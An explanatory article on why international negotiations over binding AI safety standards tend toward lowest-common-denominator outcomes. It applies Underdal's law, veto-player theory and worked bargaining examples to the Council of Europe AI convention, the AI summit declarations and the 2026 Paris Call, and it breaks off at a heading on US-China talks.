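# Lowest-common-denominator outcomes in negotiations on binding AI safety standards

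## Who negotiates AI safety standards, and what makes them binding

In international negotiation, a lowest-common-denominator outcome is an agreement no stricter than its least willing participant would accept. Critics have long used the phrase to describe treaties on pollution, trade and shipping. It now comes up for artificial intelligence too, because governments and some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to discuss common safety rules and don't all want the same ones. How much such rules could achieve depends on who has to agree to them and what each party commits to by agreeing.

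A safety standard is a rule on how developers must test, secure, report on or limit advanced AI. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Some countries have set such rules alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the reasons researchers give for setting them jointly: the harms would cross borders, checking compliance probably takes several countries because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and competing states may neglect safety to keep up with each other.

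### What a standard can require

The most familiar proposal is testing before release. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) sketches a version in which states agree on safety metrics, developers test each model against them, and a model that fails stays off the market until its developer can show that it is safe. The difficulty lies in the metrics. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive evaluations, and that rewording a prompt can shift a model's score considerably. The burden of proof is also disputed. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he recommends tests that would persuade them beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would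 require the developer to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Two governments could therefore both agree to "testing before release" while meaning different rules.

Incident reporting is easier to promise. A treaty could require its members to warn one another when a developer has a security incident or a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. Baker also considers a stronger form, in which a state notifies the others before a developer on its territory starts training an advanced model, so that they can meet to discuss precautions.

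Other standards would protect the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards its developer put around it. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights, SL1 to SL5, and a standard could name the level that a developer must reach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the point at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders at roughly SL3. Stopping the intelligence service of a leading state requires SL5, and a company may need help from its own government's security agencies to reach that level.

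Outside inspection is checking by someone other than the developer. In one proposal Belfield describes, auditors would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be running a training job that the company has not declared. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it computes. Inspectors could later visit to look for tampering, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could check that each country's system works.

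The last group of standards limits the models themselves. Because capability is hard to measure before a model exists, most proposals count the computation used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a category of "systemic risk". Developers may exceed that threshold, but doing so brings more scrutiny. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty is much stricter. It would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues review this treaty among other proposals, whose thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Belfield estimates that training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4,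 from 2023. The lowest proposed threshold would therefore cover even GPT-2, which is now outdated, while Bilge's ban would begin just above GPT-4.

Any such limit also gets looser every year unless it is revised, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want member states to meet at least annually to review theirs. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computing thresholds, think reviews may be needed every couple of months.

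Nearly all of these standards have a term that can be made stricter or looser, such as a security level, a computing threshold, a burden of proof, or a schedule for revision. Negotiators who agree on the type of rule can still disagree about how strict to make it, and this is where a reluctant party can weaken the result.

### From signature to enforcement

Lawyers often divide international commitments into "hard law", which is binding, and "soft law", which is not. The standard account of how treaties between states become binding is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

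A state first signs the treaty. Under some treaties, signing is enough to bind the state. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

Ratification is the act by which a state confirms to the other states that it consents to be bound by a treaty. It often requires a domestic vote first. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, which is one reason the country does not always ratify treaties it has signed. One state's ratification does not put a treaty into force. The treaty usually sets its own conditions for that, and if it sets none, the default rule in the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent.

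A treaty in force binds states, but private companies build almost all of the most powerful AI models, so a government must pass or maintain domestic laws that require companies in its territory to do what it has promised other states. It cannot cite its own laws to excuse a failure to comply with the treaty.

The final step, enforcement, is the weakest. A national regulator can fine a company or order it to stop, but states have no such regulator above them, and a state that breaks an agreement mostly risks protest, retaliation or the loss of something it values. Baker notes that a treaty could, unusually, place duties directly on corporations, but that states would probably still have to police them. Belfield proposes putting pressure on countries by barring those without a certified system of AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

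The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Data Phoenix's newsletter report on the signing, *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. The EU is not a member state, so more than two years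 after opening for signature the treaty still needed all three and was not in force.

The Council of Europe's convention would bind its parties if it entered into force, but it would require little of frontier developers. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other companies, a party need only "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. It would therefore mostly not cover models still in training inside a company, where several of the standards above would apply.

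Declarations skip the legal steps that treaties go through. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the Paris Call, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its subjects overlap a good deal with the list of possible standards: a common framework for evaluating frontier models, alerts about serious incidents, and mechanisms with which developers can shut down models in their control, even during training. The wording gives the signatories wide discretion. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories promise to comply strictly with rigorous standards, but each country's own authorities establish or recognise those standards, so the promise sets no common minimum. The text has no provision for ratification, and because companies signed alongside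 governments, it doesn't fit the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty as an agreement between states. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Company pledges, such as the Frontier Safety Commitments developers made around the 2024 Seoul AI summit, are looser still, because a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Soft law still matters, though. Baker expects any later binding regime to take much of its shape from the voluntary arrangements already in place, and a government can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty once it knows the practice is workable for companies.

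Whatever an agreement's legal force, negotiators must first adopt its text, and the rules for doing so vary. Unanimity requires every party to vote yes, so a single no vote or abstention stops the text. Under consensus, the chair declares the text adopted if no party formally objects. Any party can therefore block it, but a reluctant party can let it through by staying silent. Majority voting requires only a fixed share of the votes. The Vienna Convention's default for an international conference is two thirds of the states present and voting. Outvoted states cannot stop the text, but it does not bind them unless they choose to ratify it.

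### The parties in December 2026

The United States and China matter more than other states because the leading developers work under their jurisdiction. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the AI division of SpaceX. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others, which are somewhat behind. Both governments have traditionally disliked international rules that touch on sovereignty or national security. Neither signed the Paris Call, and China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention. But in September 2026 they agreed on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to the Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

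Nearly all states lack a leading AI developer, but they differ greatly in what they bring to negotiations. The EU has a large market, and its AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on that market. France and Canada have smaller developers, Mistral and Cohere. The United Kingdom has a government institute that tests frontier models. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Belfield reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Most poorer countries have nothing comparable. Their claim to a seat rests on their exposure to harm, since a malfunctioning or misused model can hurt people outside the country that built it. Baker adds that people in the Global South may be the least likely to see the economic gains. Among the nine states that signed in Paris, Sierra Leone is the clearest example of such a country.

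Few companies develop frontier models. Belfield thought in 2024 that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies in the world, because frontier models cost so much to train. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese company.

The rules depend on which of these parties are bargaining. States can negotiate a treaty with one another, but no state has to accept one. Firms might agree on a shared testing practice, or promise to stop work together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed such a scheme, called coordinated pausing, in which tests for dangerous capabilities help determine whether developers continue. No legislature backs such a promise, and each firm has to wonder whether its competitors will keep it.

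A firm's bargaining with its own government differs because the government can legislate. The government may still listen closely to the firm, because the firm knows far more about its models than the regulator does and the government may want those models for its economy or armed forces. The outcome also affects diplomacy, because a government that cannot get its own developers to accept inspection cannot offer inspection to a foreign rival. When the Paris signatories discussed sharing information about incidents, they considered sharing between companies and government, between governments, and between AI companies.

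A national government can impose a safety standard on a company that refuses it. Nobody has that power over the United States or China, and no firm has it over another firm. If all parties must agree, the least willing one may determine how strict the standard is.

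## The argument that the least willing party sets the standard

The political scientist Arild Underdal gave this argument its standard form in 1980, in a book about how states manage the fisheries of the North-East Atlantic. He concluded that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" when a joint measure needs the agreement of all significant parties and they judge it "only on its own merits". Scholars call this the law of the least ambitious program. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) sets out the assumptions behind it and mentions some informal versions, such as the German general Klaus Naumann's remark that the slowest ship sets the pace for a convoy.

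If the premises of Underdal's law hold, its conclusion follows almost automatically, so disagreements about whether the law applies to a particular negotiation are mostly about whether the premises hold there.

### The premises

Underdal begins by observing that states make most of their joint decisions by negotiating agreements, which usually need the consent of every state they are meant to cover. A state's consent may in turn depend on people at home. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of Germany, where the least enthusiastic of the federal states, the Länder, may determine the position Germany takes into European talks. In the United States, a minority of senators can stop a treaty. The least willing party may therefore be a faction inside a country whose government is willing to sign.

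He also assumes that states base their bargaining positions on what they expect to happen with and without an agreement. A state's acceptance limit, the strictest standard it would sign rather than have no agreement, therefore depends partly on its forecasts. Two governments that care equally about their citizens can have very different acceptance limits for AI standards because only one thinks a catastrophe is likely. Without reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, there is less evidence for these forecasts than for forecasts about fish stocks, and a serious incident could change them quickly.

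Underdal assumes that each state counts only its own payoff, which rules out both generosity and rivalry. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988), a study of how governments decide together in West Germany and the European Community, describes what it would take to relax this assumption. Scharpf distinguishes "bargaining", where each participant agrees only if it expects to do at least as well as it would without cooperation, from "problem solving", where participants share a goal and will accept uncompensated sacrifices to reach it. He doubts that altruism plays much of a role between governments, but suggests that a sense of common vulnerability might, citing research that credits it with helping the smaller European states reach consensus. But he thinks such attitudes are fragile without a tradition behind them, and that decision-making may settle only into bargaining. Underdal's assumption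 therefore looks like a reasonable default, though it would hold somewhat less well for a danger that every government felt equally exposed to.

The argument assumes that states judge a safety standard on its own merits, with nothing else tied to it. Nobody pays the reluctant state to sign or offers it a concession on tariffs or chips. If they did, that state would be judging a larger bargain, and the strictest standard it would accept on its own would no longer determine the outcome.

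Hovi and Sprinz point out that Underdal implicitly assumed that if talks fail, each state acts alone, with no earlier agreement to fall back on. This is roughly the situation for frontier AI in late 2026, at least outside the European Union.

Underdal did not think real states always behave this way. According to Hovi and Sprinz, he regarded his assumptions about state behaviour as helpful simplifications.

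### A worked example

Suppose that three states, A, B and C, negotiate a single safety standard. Its strictness is a number, s, where zero means no common standard, and whatever they agree applies to all three or to none. Each state's gain from the standard is

b·s − s²/2

The benefit, b·s, grows steadily as the standard gets stricter. The cost, s²/2, grows slowly at first and then faster, much as a developer can adopt basic security cheaply but would have to spend heavily to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The number b measures how much a state values the protection, and is 8 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. If the talks fail, each state gains zero.

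A state's gain is highest at s = b, where one more unit of strictness adds as much cost as benefit. Beyond that point the gain shrinks, and it reaches zero at s = 2b. So C would like a standard of 2 best, but it would sign anything up to 4, its acceptance limit, rather than have no agreement. The limits of B and A are 10 and 16.

| Standard (s) | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
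| 2 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | −16 | 24 |

The three states together do best at 5. But C loses 2.5 there compared with no agreement, and it refuses. A gains 27.5 and could easily make up C's loss, but then C would no longer be judging the standard on its own merits. The law therefore predicts a standard of at most 4. (At exactly 4, C is indifferent, so a real negotiator would leave it a little more.)

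The standard will not be below 2 either, if the parties bargain sensibly, because up to that point all three gain from making it stricter. Between 2 and 4, their interests conflict. If A can credibly make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose something close to 4, and C will accept. If C can make such an offer, it will propose 2, which the others prefer to no agreement. Underdal's premises do not determine who has this power.

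Many writers who use the term "lowest common denominator" confuse the standard that C would accept with the standard that C wants. In some economic models, the term does refer to what C wants. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) describes models of environmental treaties in which each country proposes a tax rate or a cut in emissions and all of them adopt the smallest proposal, under what Finus calls the least common denominator rule. If A, B and C each proposed the standard they liked best, that rule would give 2. The name of Underdal's law can be misread in the same way, since the "least ambitious program" sounds like the one the least ambitious party proposed. Even Hovi and Sprinz, after quoting Underdal correctly, write at one point that under the law the position of the least ambitious actor prevails.

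The two readings imply quite different amounts of harm. At a standard of 4, the states get a total of 36 out of a possible 37.5, so they lose only 4 per cent by needing C's consent. At a standard of 2, they lose 36 per cent. If the talks end at 2, C's veto explains why the standard is no higher than 4, but the drop from 4 to 2 results from how the parties bargained, and A and B might have done better even with C's veto.

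The small loss at 4 also depends on C being only moderately reluctant. If C's b were 0.5 instead of 2, its limit would fall to 1, where the total gain is 12. The best standard would then produce about 30. A state that saw no benefit in the standard would have a limit of zero, and the talks would fail.

Finus himself gives a reason not to assume that a modest treaty is a bad one. In his model, countries are free to stay out of a treaty. When members choose the target that is best for them jointly, the temptation to leave is so strong that only two or three countries remain in his two examples. A more modest target can attract enough extra members to reduce total emissions further. However, the countries in his model are identical, so none is less willing than the rest. His result is therefore a separate argument for modest targets from the one about the least willing party, and it doesn't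 apply where a standard binds everyone or no one.

Scholars have applied the law most readily to international climate policy. Victor (2016), who worked with Underdal, argues in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* that a universal agreement among countries with very different preferences could succeed only if it was watered down to suit the least ambitious. He thinks this happened with the 1992 climate convention. The Kyoto Protocol instead put its obligations on a narrower group, and the Copenhagen talks ended in gridlock. This history supports the law less than it seems to, because only the watered-down convention is the outcome that Underdal's sentence describes. Gridlock is compatible with the law, which sets an upper limit but does not guarantee that the parties will reach it. Hovi and Sprinz note that parties may fail to agree even when they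 all prefer several of the proposals to the status quo. But if dilution, a smaller group and deadlock all count in the law's favour, it is hard to say which outcome would count against it.

Victor's account is more useful on how legal form affects what a state will accept. He reports that research on the European acid rain agreements showed that governments were wary of binding commitments they might be unable to honour, and offered more ambitious goals when these were not binding. In the example, C might sign a treaty with a standard of 4 and a non-binding declaration with a standard of 6. The stricter declaration might not do more good, since C could ignore it. But Victor points to the North Sea, where regular high-level conferences and reviews of implementation turned ambitious goals into plans that governments followed.

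### Agreements with several provisions

A real AI agreement would have more than one term to settle. Suppose that A, B and C negotiate separately over testing, over the disclosure of test results and over outside inspection, and that they have these acceptance limits:

| | Testing | Disclosure | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Strictest level all accept | 2 | 3 | 2 |

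State A might have a capable testing institute but developers who guard their trade secrets. State B might be willing to publish almost anything but not want foreigners inside data centres that its armed forces use. State C might welcome inspectors but have nobody qualified to run demanding tests.

If the three states settle each provision separately, the agreement can be no stricter than (2, 3, 2). Each state would have accepted something much stricter overall, since A's limits add up to 18 and B's and C's to 17 each, while the agreement adds up to 7. The agreement matches each state's own limit on one provision and is weaker on the other two. In the earlier example, the most reluctant state at least considered the outcome strict. Here no state does, and there is no obvious laggard to blame, because each state is the least willing on one subject and among the more willing on the other two.

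Leaving out a difficult state raises only the standards that it alone was holding down. Without C, the testing standard could rise from 2 to 7, but disclosure would stay at 3 and inspection at 2. Without B, only inspection would improve. The more provisions there are, the more likely it is that every party will hold down at least one.

Something similar has happened with the treaties of the European Union, which governments revise at intergovernmental conferences where every member state must agree. König and Slapin (2006), in *The Laeken Convention and European Integration*, write that this requirement has often led to strife and to bargaining down to the lowest common denominator. In the talks that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam, negotiators dropped the most contentious institutional reforms. Dropping a provision is the extreme case of the arithmetic above, in which the common level is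 zero.

This result assumes that the states treat each provision separately. A might accept more disclosure in return for more inspection, in which case (2, 3, 2) would no longer be the limit. How often negotiators manage such trades is an empirical question, but having several provisions gives them something to trade, which they lacked when the talks concerned a single number.

### Veto players and the joint decision trap

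Political scientists have two other theories about decisions that need everyone's consent. Some authors equate them with Underdal's law, but they make different predictions once a common rule exists.

George Tsebelis developed the theory of veto players to compare national political systems. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. For ordinary American legislation, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, unless Congress overrides the president. Tsebelis calls the set of alternatives that all veto players prefer to the status quo its winset. If the winset is empty, the status quo cannot change. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and the winset also shrinks as the players' preferences move further apart.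 A new player whose preferences lie between those of the existing players is "absorbed", meaning that it does not affect the winset.

Suppose that A, B and C already have a treaty with a standard of 6, which continues unless all three agree to change it. Perhaps C signed under an earlier government that valued the protection more. C now loses 6 compared with having no standard and wants a lower one, but A, which would like 8, refuses. The standard stays at 6, well above the 4 that C would accept in a new negotiation. If the existing standard were 3, A and B would want to raise it, but C would refuse and it would stay at 3. Any existing standard from 2 to 8 would stay in place, because moving it in either direction would make A or C worse off. B would like 5, but taking away its veto would change nothing, because A or C would already block any move.

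Veto player theory thus predicts that the status quo survives, whether strict or lax, while Underdal's law predicts a lax result because it assumes that the parties start with no common rule. Tsebelis says that whether an observer should want stability depends on whether she likes the status quo.

Scharpf reaches a similar conclusion from the history of actual policies. His joint decision trap has two conditions: a central government's decisions depend directly on the agreement of its member governments, and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. These conditions create a trap because the result of disagreement changes once the system is in place. When members first set up the system, disagreement means that they all go on acting separately, so they agree only if each expects to benefit or if somebody compensates the unwilling. After that, disagreement means that the existing policy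 continues, so a single member that still prefers it can keep it in place even if it has become a bad policy by its original criteria.

His main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy. France wanted access to the whole European market for its farmers, and Germany wanted to protect the high prices its own farmers received. The compromise opened the market and kept prices close to the German level, with a common fund that had to buy whatever farmers could not sell. Surpluses grew, and the cost rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Britain and, to a lesser extent, Germany, both net contributors to the Community budget, tried to restrain the spending, but even limited changes came only in 1984, under the threat of a British exit and of the policy's bankruptcy. Unanimity had preserved an extensive and expensive program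 rather than producing a minimal one.

Scharpf adds that members may lose the ability to act alone if the common system takes over a policy area and they then cannot agree on what to do. In the case of AI, a state that had given up its power to set testing rules might be left with an outdated common rule that it could not tighten.

Both results depend on members being unable or unwilling to leave. Scharpf says he means systems that members cannot leave, and Hovi and Sprinz remark that a country may lose less by leaving an environmental treaty than by leaving the European Union. C could not hold down an existing standard of 6 by voting, but it could threaten to leave if the treaty allowed withdrawal. The easier withdrawal is, the closer the parties come to the situation Underdal describes, in which C's acceptance limit again constrains the standard.

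### Two meanings of "ambitious"

Part of the confusion between these theories comes from the word "ambitious". Hovi and Sprinz distinguish a program that departs far from the status quo from one that involves more cooperation, which they define as more parties, more issues, stricter regulation or more supranational authority.

The ambition of a proposal can mean its distance from the status quo or the level of cooperation it requires. If a standard of 4 is already in force, proposals to raise it to 6 and to cut it to 2 are equally ambitious in the first sense, but in the second sense 6 is more ambitious than 4, and 4 is more ambitious than 2. The difference matters when someone proposes to weaken a rule, but hardly at all where no common standard exists, since any standard would then both depart from the status quo and increase cooperation. Hovi and Sprinz use the cooperation meaning, which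 is the only one that fits the idea that the least willing party holds a standard down.

The law needs at least a rank order of proposals, and so in effect a single scale. Hovi and Sprinz concede that when one program covers more issues and another imposes stricter rules, it may be far from clear which involves more cooperation. The Council of Europe's convention, with many signatories and few demands on frontier developers, is hard to rank against Tolga Bilge's much stricter draft treaty. In the example with three provisions, adding up the numbers provides a scale, but only by treating a point of testing as equal to a point of inspection, which A, B and C might each reject. Without an agreed scale, calling a government "the least ambitious" in AI talks means little unless the speaker names the provision.

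### Underdal's own qualifications

Underdal allowed in 1980 that arguments, side payments or political pressure could sometimes move a reluctant party. In the worked example, an argument would change how much C values the standard. If new evidence persuaded C that b was 3 rather than 2, the highest standard it would accept would rise from 4 to 6, above the level that is best for the three states together. A payment of 2.5 would compensate C for accepting a standard of 5. Pressure makes refusal worse for C. A penalty of 2.5 for staying out would have the same effect on C's decision as the payment, but would leave C worse off than the payment would.

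He nevertheless thought that the process favoured opponents of new measures. He wrote that in most cases those who want international management bear the burden of proof, while most of those who oppose it have a veto. Evenly balanced evidence would therefore leave things as they are, which puts anyone proposing AI standards at a disadvantage.

In 1998 Underdal narrowed the claim about vetoes, arguing that only a pivotal party, one indispensable to the agreement, can block the others by refusing. If the standard in the example worked just as well without C, A and B could ignore C's limit of 4, leaving B's limit of 10. A and B would jointly do best at 6.5, which is below that limit, so needing each other's consent would not reduce their joint gain. An indispensable party can also be a group of states. Jupille (1999), in *The European Union and International Outcomes*, argues that the EU can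 decisively shape an international result when its members, then fifteen, use their combined power to back one position and make that position critical to any agreement.

Size alone does not make a state indispensable. Hovi and Sprinz point to the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. But a treaty that survives a refusal can still fail at its purpose. Victor argued that Kyoto's strategy could not work for long because most of the growth in emissions came from countries that had not accepted limits.

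## What negotiations on AI rules have produced so far

Since 2022, governments have negotiated about AI in a Council of Europe treaty committee, at a series of summits, around the Paris Call, and in direct talks between the United States and China. None of these negotiations has yet produced a binding limit on how frontier developers train or release their models. That looks like what Underdal's law predicts, but a weak text can have causes other than a reluctant party's veto.

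### Telling a veto from shared low ambition

In the worked example, A, B and C prefer standards of 8, 5 and 2, and C's veto keeps the agreement between 2 and 4. If A and B cared as little about the protection as C does, all three would prefer 2 and agree on it without anybody giving way. Someone who sees only a treaty with a standard of 2 therefore can't tell whether A gave up a good deal or nothing to reach it.

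A state that signs a standard shows that it would accept rules at least that strict. A state that refuses shows that the standard was too strict for it, or that it objected to something other than strictness. Neither decision shows how much stricter a standard the signatories would have accepted.

A weak text is therefore evidence for the law only if some party wanted a stricter provision and gave it up because another party, whose consent it needed, would not accept it. If every party wanted little, the text is not evidence about the effect of vetoes. The best evidence of what a party wanted is a draft or negotiating mandate from before the outcome was known, or legislation that already binds the party's own companies. Speeches are worse evidence because a party can call for strict rules without committing itself to them. Only the wishes of parties to the negotiation count, because campaign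 groups nearly always want more than governments do, and including them would make almost every treaty seem to confirm the law.

### The Council of Europe convention

The convention is the best documented of the AI negotiations. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the talks from documents, press reports and interviews with seven people, including a government negotiator, a European Commission official and two members of the bureau of the committee that drafted the treaty. Seven interviews conducted more than a year later are weak evidence for details, but they are enough to establish who took which position on the main disputes.

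All 46 member states of the Council of Europe could vote in the committee, while the United States, Canada and Japan attended as observers without votes. Even so, the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, dominated the talks.

The negotiators disagreed most sharply about private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state exempted them (opt-out). The United States wanted it to cover them only if a state chose to include them (opt-in). It accepted automatic coverage only for companies working on behalf of public agencies, which American law already allowed the government to regulate. Congress was still debating its own approach to AI, and the Biden administration could not commit to rules it had no power to impose at home. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

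The opt-in approach prevailed, but the Commission secured the duty to address the risks from private companies, and each state must declare on ratifying how it will do so. The result was somewhat stricter than the United States had wanted and much weaker than the Commission's proposal. This roughly matches the worked example, in which the outcome falls between the terms the least willing party likes best and the strictest terms it will sign.

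The case meets most of the test's criteria. The EU sincerely wanted wider coverage, since its AI Act was about to impose duties on companies in its own market, and it gave way so that the United States would sign. The reason American consent mattered fits less well. The United States had no vote and could not have stopped the members from adopting a stricter treaty. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states, as well as the Commission, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious one because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty contained. So the United States had something like a veto, but only because the Europeans valued its signature more than the provision they gave up for it.

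They have received little in return so far. The United States signed but has not ratified, and Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because they expected the treaty to become a global standard. A government such as China's would then have to accept limits on how its security services use AI, or stay out. The EU could not agree because its member states never gave the Commission a mandate to include national security. They had insisted during the drafting of the AI Act that security and defence were national responsibilities. The Americans eventually accepted an exemption, with only an understanding that states would conduct the exempted activities in line with international law, including human rights law.

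Here too, one side wanted more and gave way, though nobody can be sure how much more it wanted. The United States was never offered a treaty that covered its intelligence agencies, because the Commission had no authority to agree to one.

The two disputes resemble the earlier example with several provisions, in which each state is the least willing on a different subject. The United States kept the treaty's rules on companies weak, and the EU did the same to its rules on national security. In principle they might have traded, with the Americans accepting stronger rules on companies in return for stronger rules on national security. But neither side had much to offer, because the American negotiators had no law from Congress and the Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states.

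Negotiations over research and development went differently. Campaign groups wanted obligations to apply from the design stage, and some asked for compulsory impact assessments before a system was built. Government officials broadly resisted, because they feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation and thought the risks to rights arose mainly when people used the systems. The final text refers to the whole life cycle of an AI system but leaves states free to decide what to do about its early stages. Hoxtell names no government that pushed for more. By the test, this is low ambition that all the parties shared, so it does not support Underdal's law.

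The convention's weak coverage of models still in training is the gap that matters most for frontier developers, and a veto therefore explains it less well than it explains the other gaps. The companies seem to have found little to worry about in the July 2023 draft. Meta, Microsoft and IBM had all taken part, but business attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably once the draft was out.

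Governments kept the campaign groups out of the drafting group, but the campaigners still won a requirement that states assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Persuasion can evidently make a text a little stricter without changing who has to consent to it.

### The summit declarations

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments issued non-binding declarations at four AI summits.

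| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | Recognises severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27, plus the EU | Yes | No | Plans to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Access to AI and its economic benefits |

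At Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they agreed on no rules. In Seoul, ministers went further and set out to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them. China attended but did not sign. The later declarations attracted two to three times as many states and had less to do with dangerous models.

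Texts with more signatories have, roughly, had weaker safety content. China did not sign the text that came closest to setting a specific standard, and the text with the most signatories places very few demands on any developer. A defender of the law could read the sequence as a series of concessions, each made to bring in more reluctant states.

That reading has several problems. The number of signatories hardly changed between Bletchley Park and Seoul, while the content became more specific. The two states that refused to sign in Paris did not do so because the text was too strict about frontier safety. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, warned there against excessive regulation of any kind. The British government complained that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security, which is closer to an objection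 that the text was too thin. Underdal's law concerns parties that refuse a measure because it demands too much, so it does not cover a refusal on the grounds that a measure demands too little.

The summits' subject also changed with their hosts. The British government had called the first summit to discuss frontier risks. France and India gave more attention to adoption, investment and development, which many of the newly invited states cared about most. If most of the governments attending preferred to discuss access to AI, then safety received little attention because the topic had changed, and no government had to compromise. The American government had also changed by the time of the Paris summit.

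The summits would pass the test only if there were a record of a government proposing, say, a common risk threshold and then withdrawing it to keep another government's signature. Without an account of who proposed what, like Hoxtell's for the convention, the correlation between many signatories and weak content is only suggestive.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026, President Macron of France brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The first reports differed on who had signed the resulting declaration. Stanciuc's list left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which are on the official list from Government.nl, and included the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

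The participants recorded a consensus on the "urgency" of tangible results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The commitments that follow include no deadlines, no common limit on risk and no way for one signatory to verify what another is doing. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information on incidents and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations.

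The developers make the firmest promises, committing to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to build the shutdown mechanisms. The language is weaker on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, but the developers only acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of openness. Several of the signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts them. It would not be surprising if these companies had kept this provision weak, but no public account of the drafting shows that they did.

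The Paris Call went ahead without the United States and China, so neither had to consent to its text. The nine governments could have adopted deadlines and common limits among themselves if they had badly wanted them and only those two states had stood in the way. They did not, which suggests either that their own ambitions were modest or that another signatory, perhaps a company, was the least willing party.

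Another possibility, made plausible by the Council of Europe talks, is that the signatories kept the text loose in the hope that the United States would join later. In that case, a state that never signed would still have influenced the text. Britain, at least, seems to regard the declaration as a beginning. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. But that plan doesn't show that Britain asked for more in Paris and gave way.

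### Talks between the United States and China

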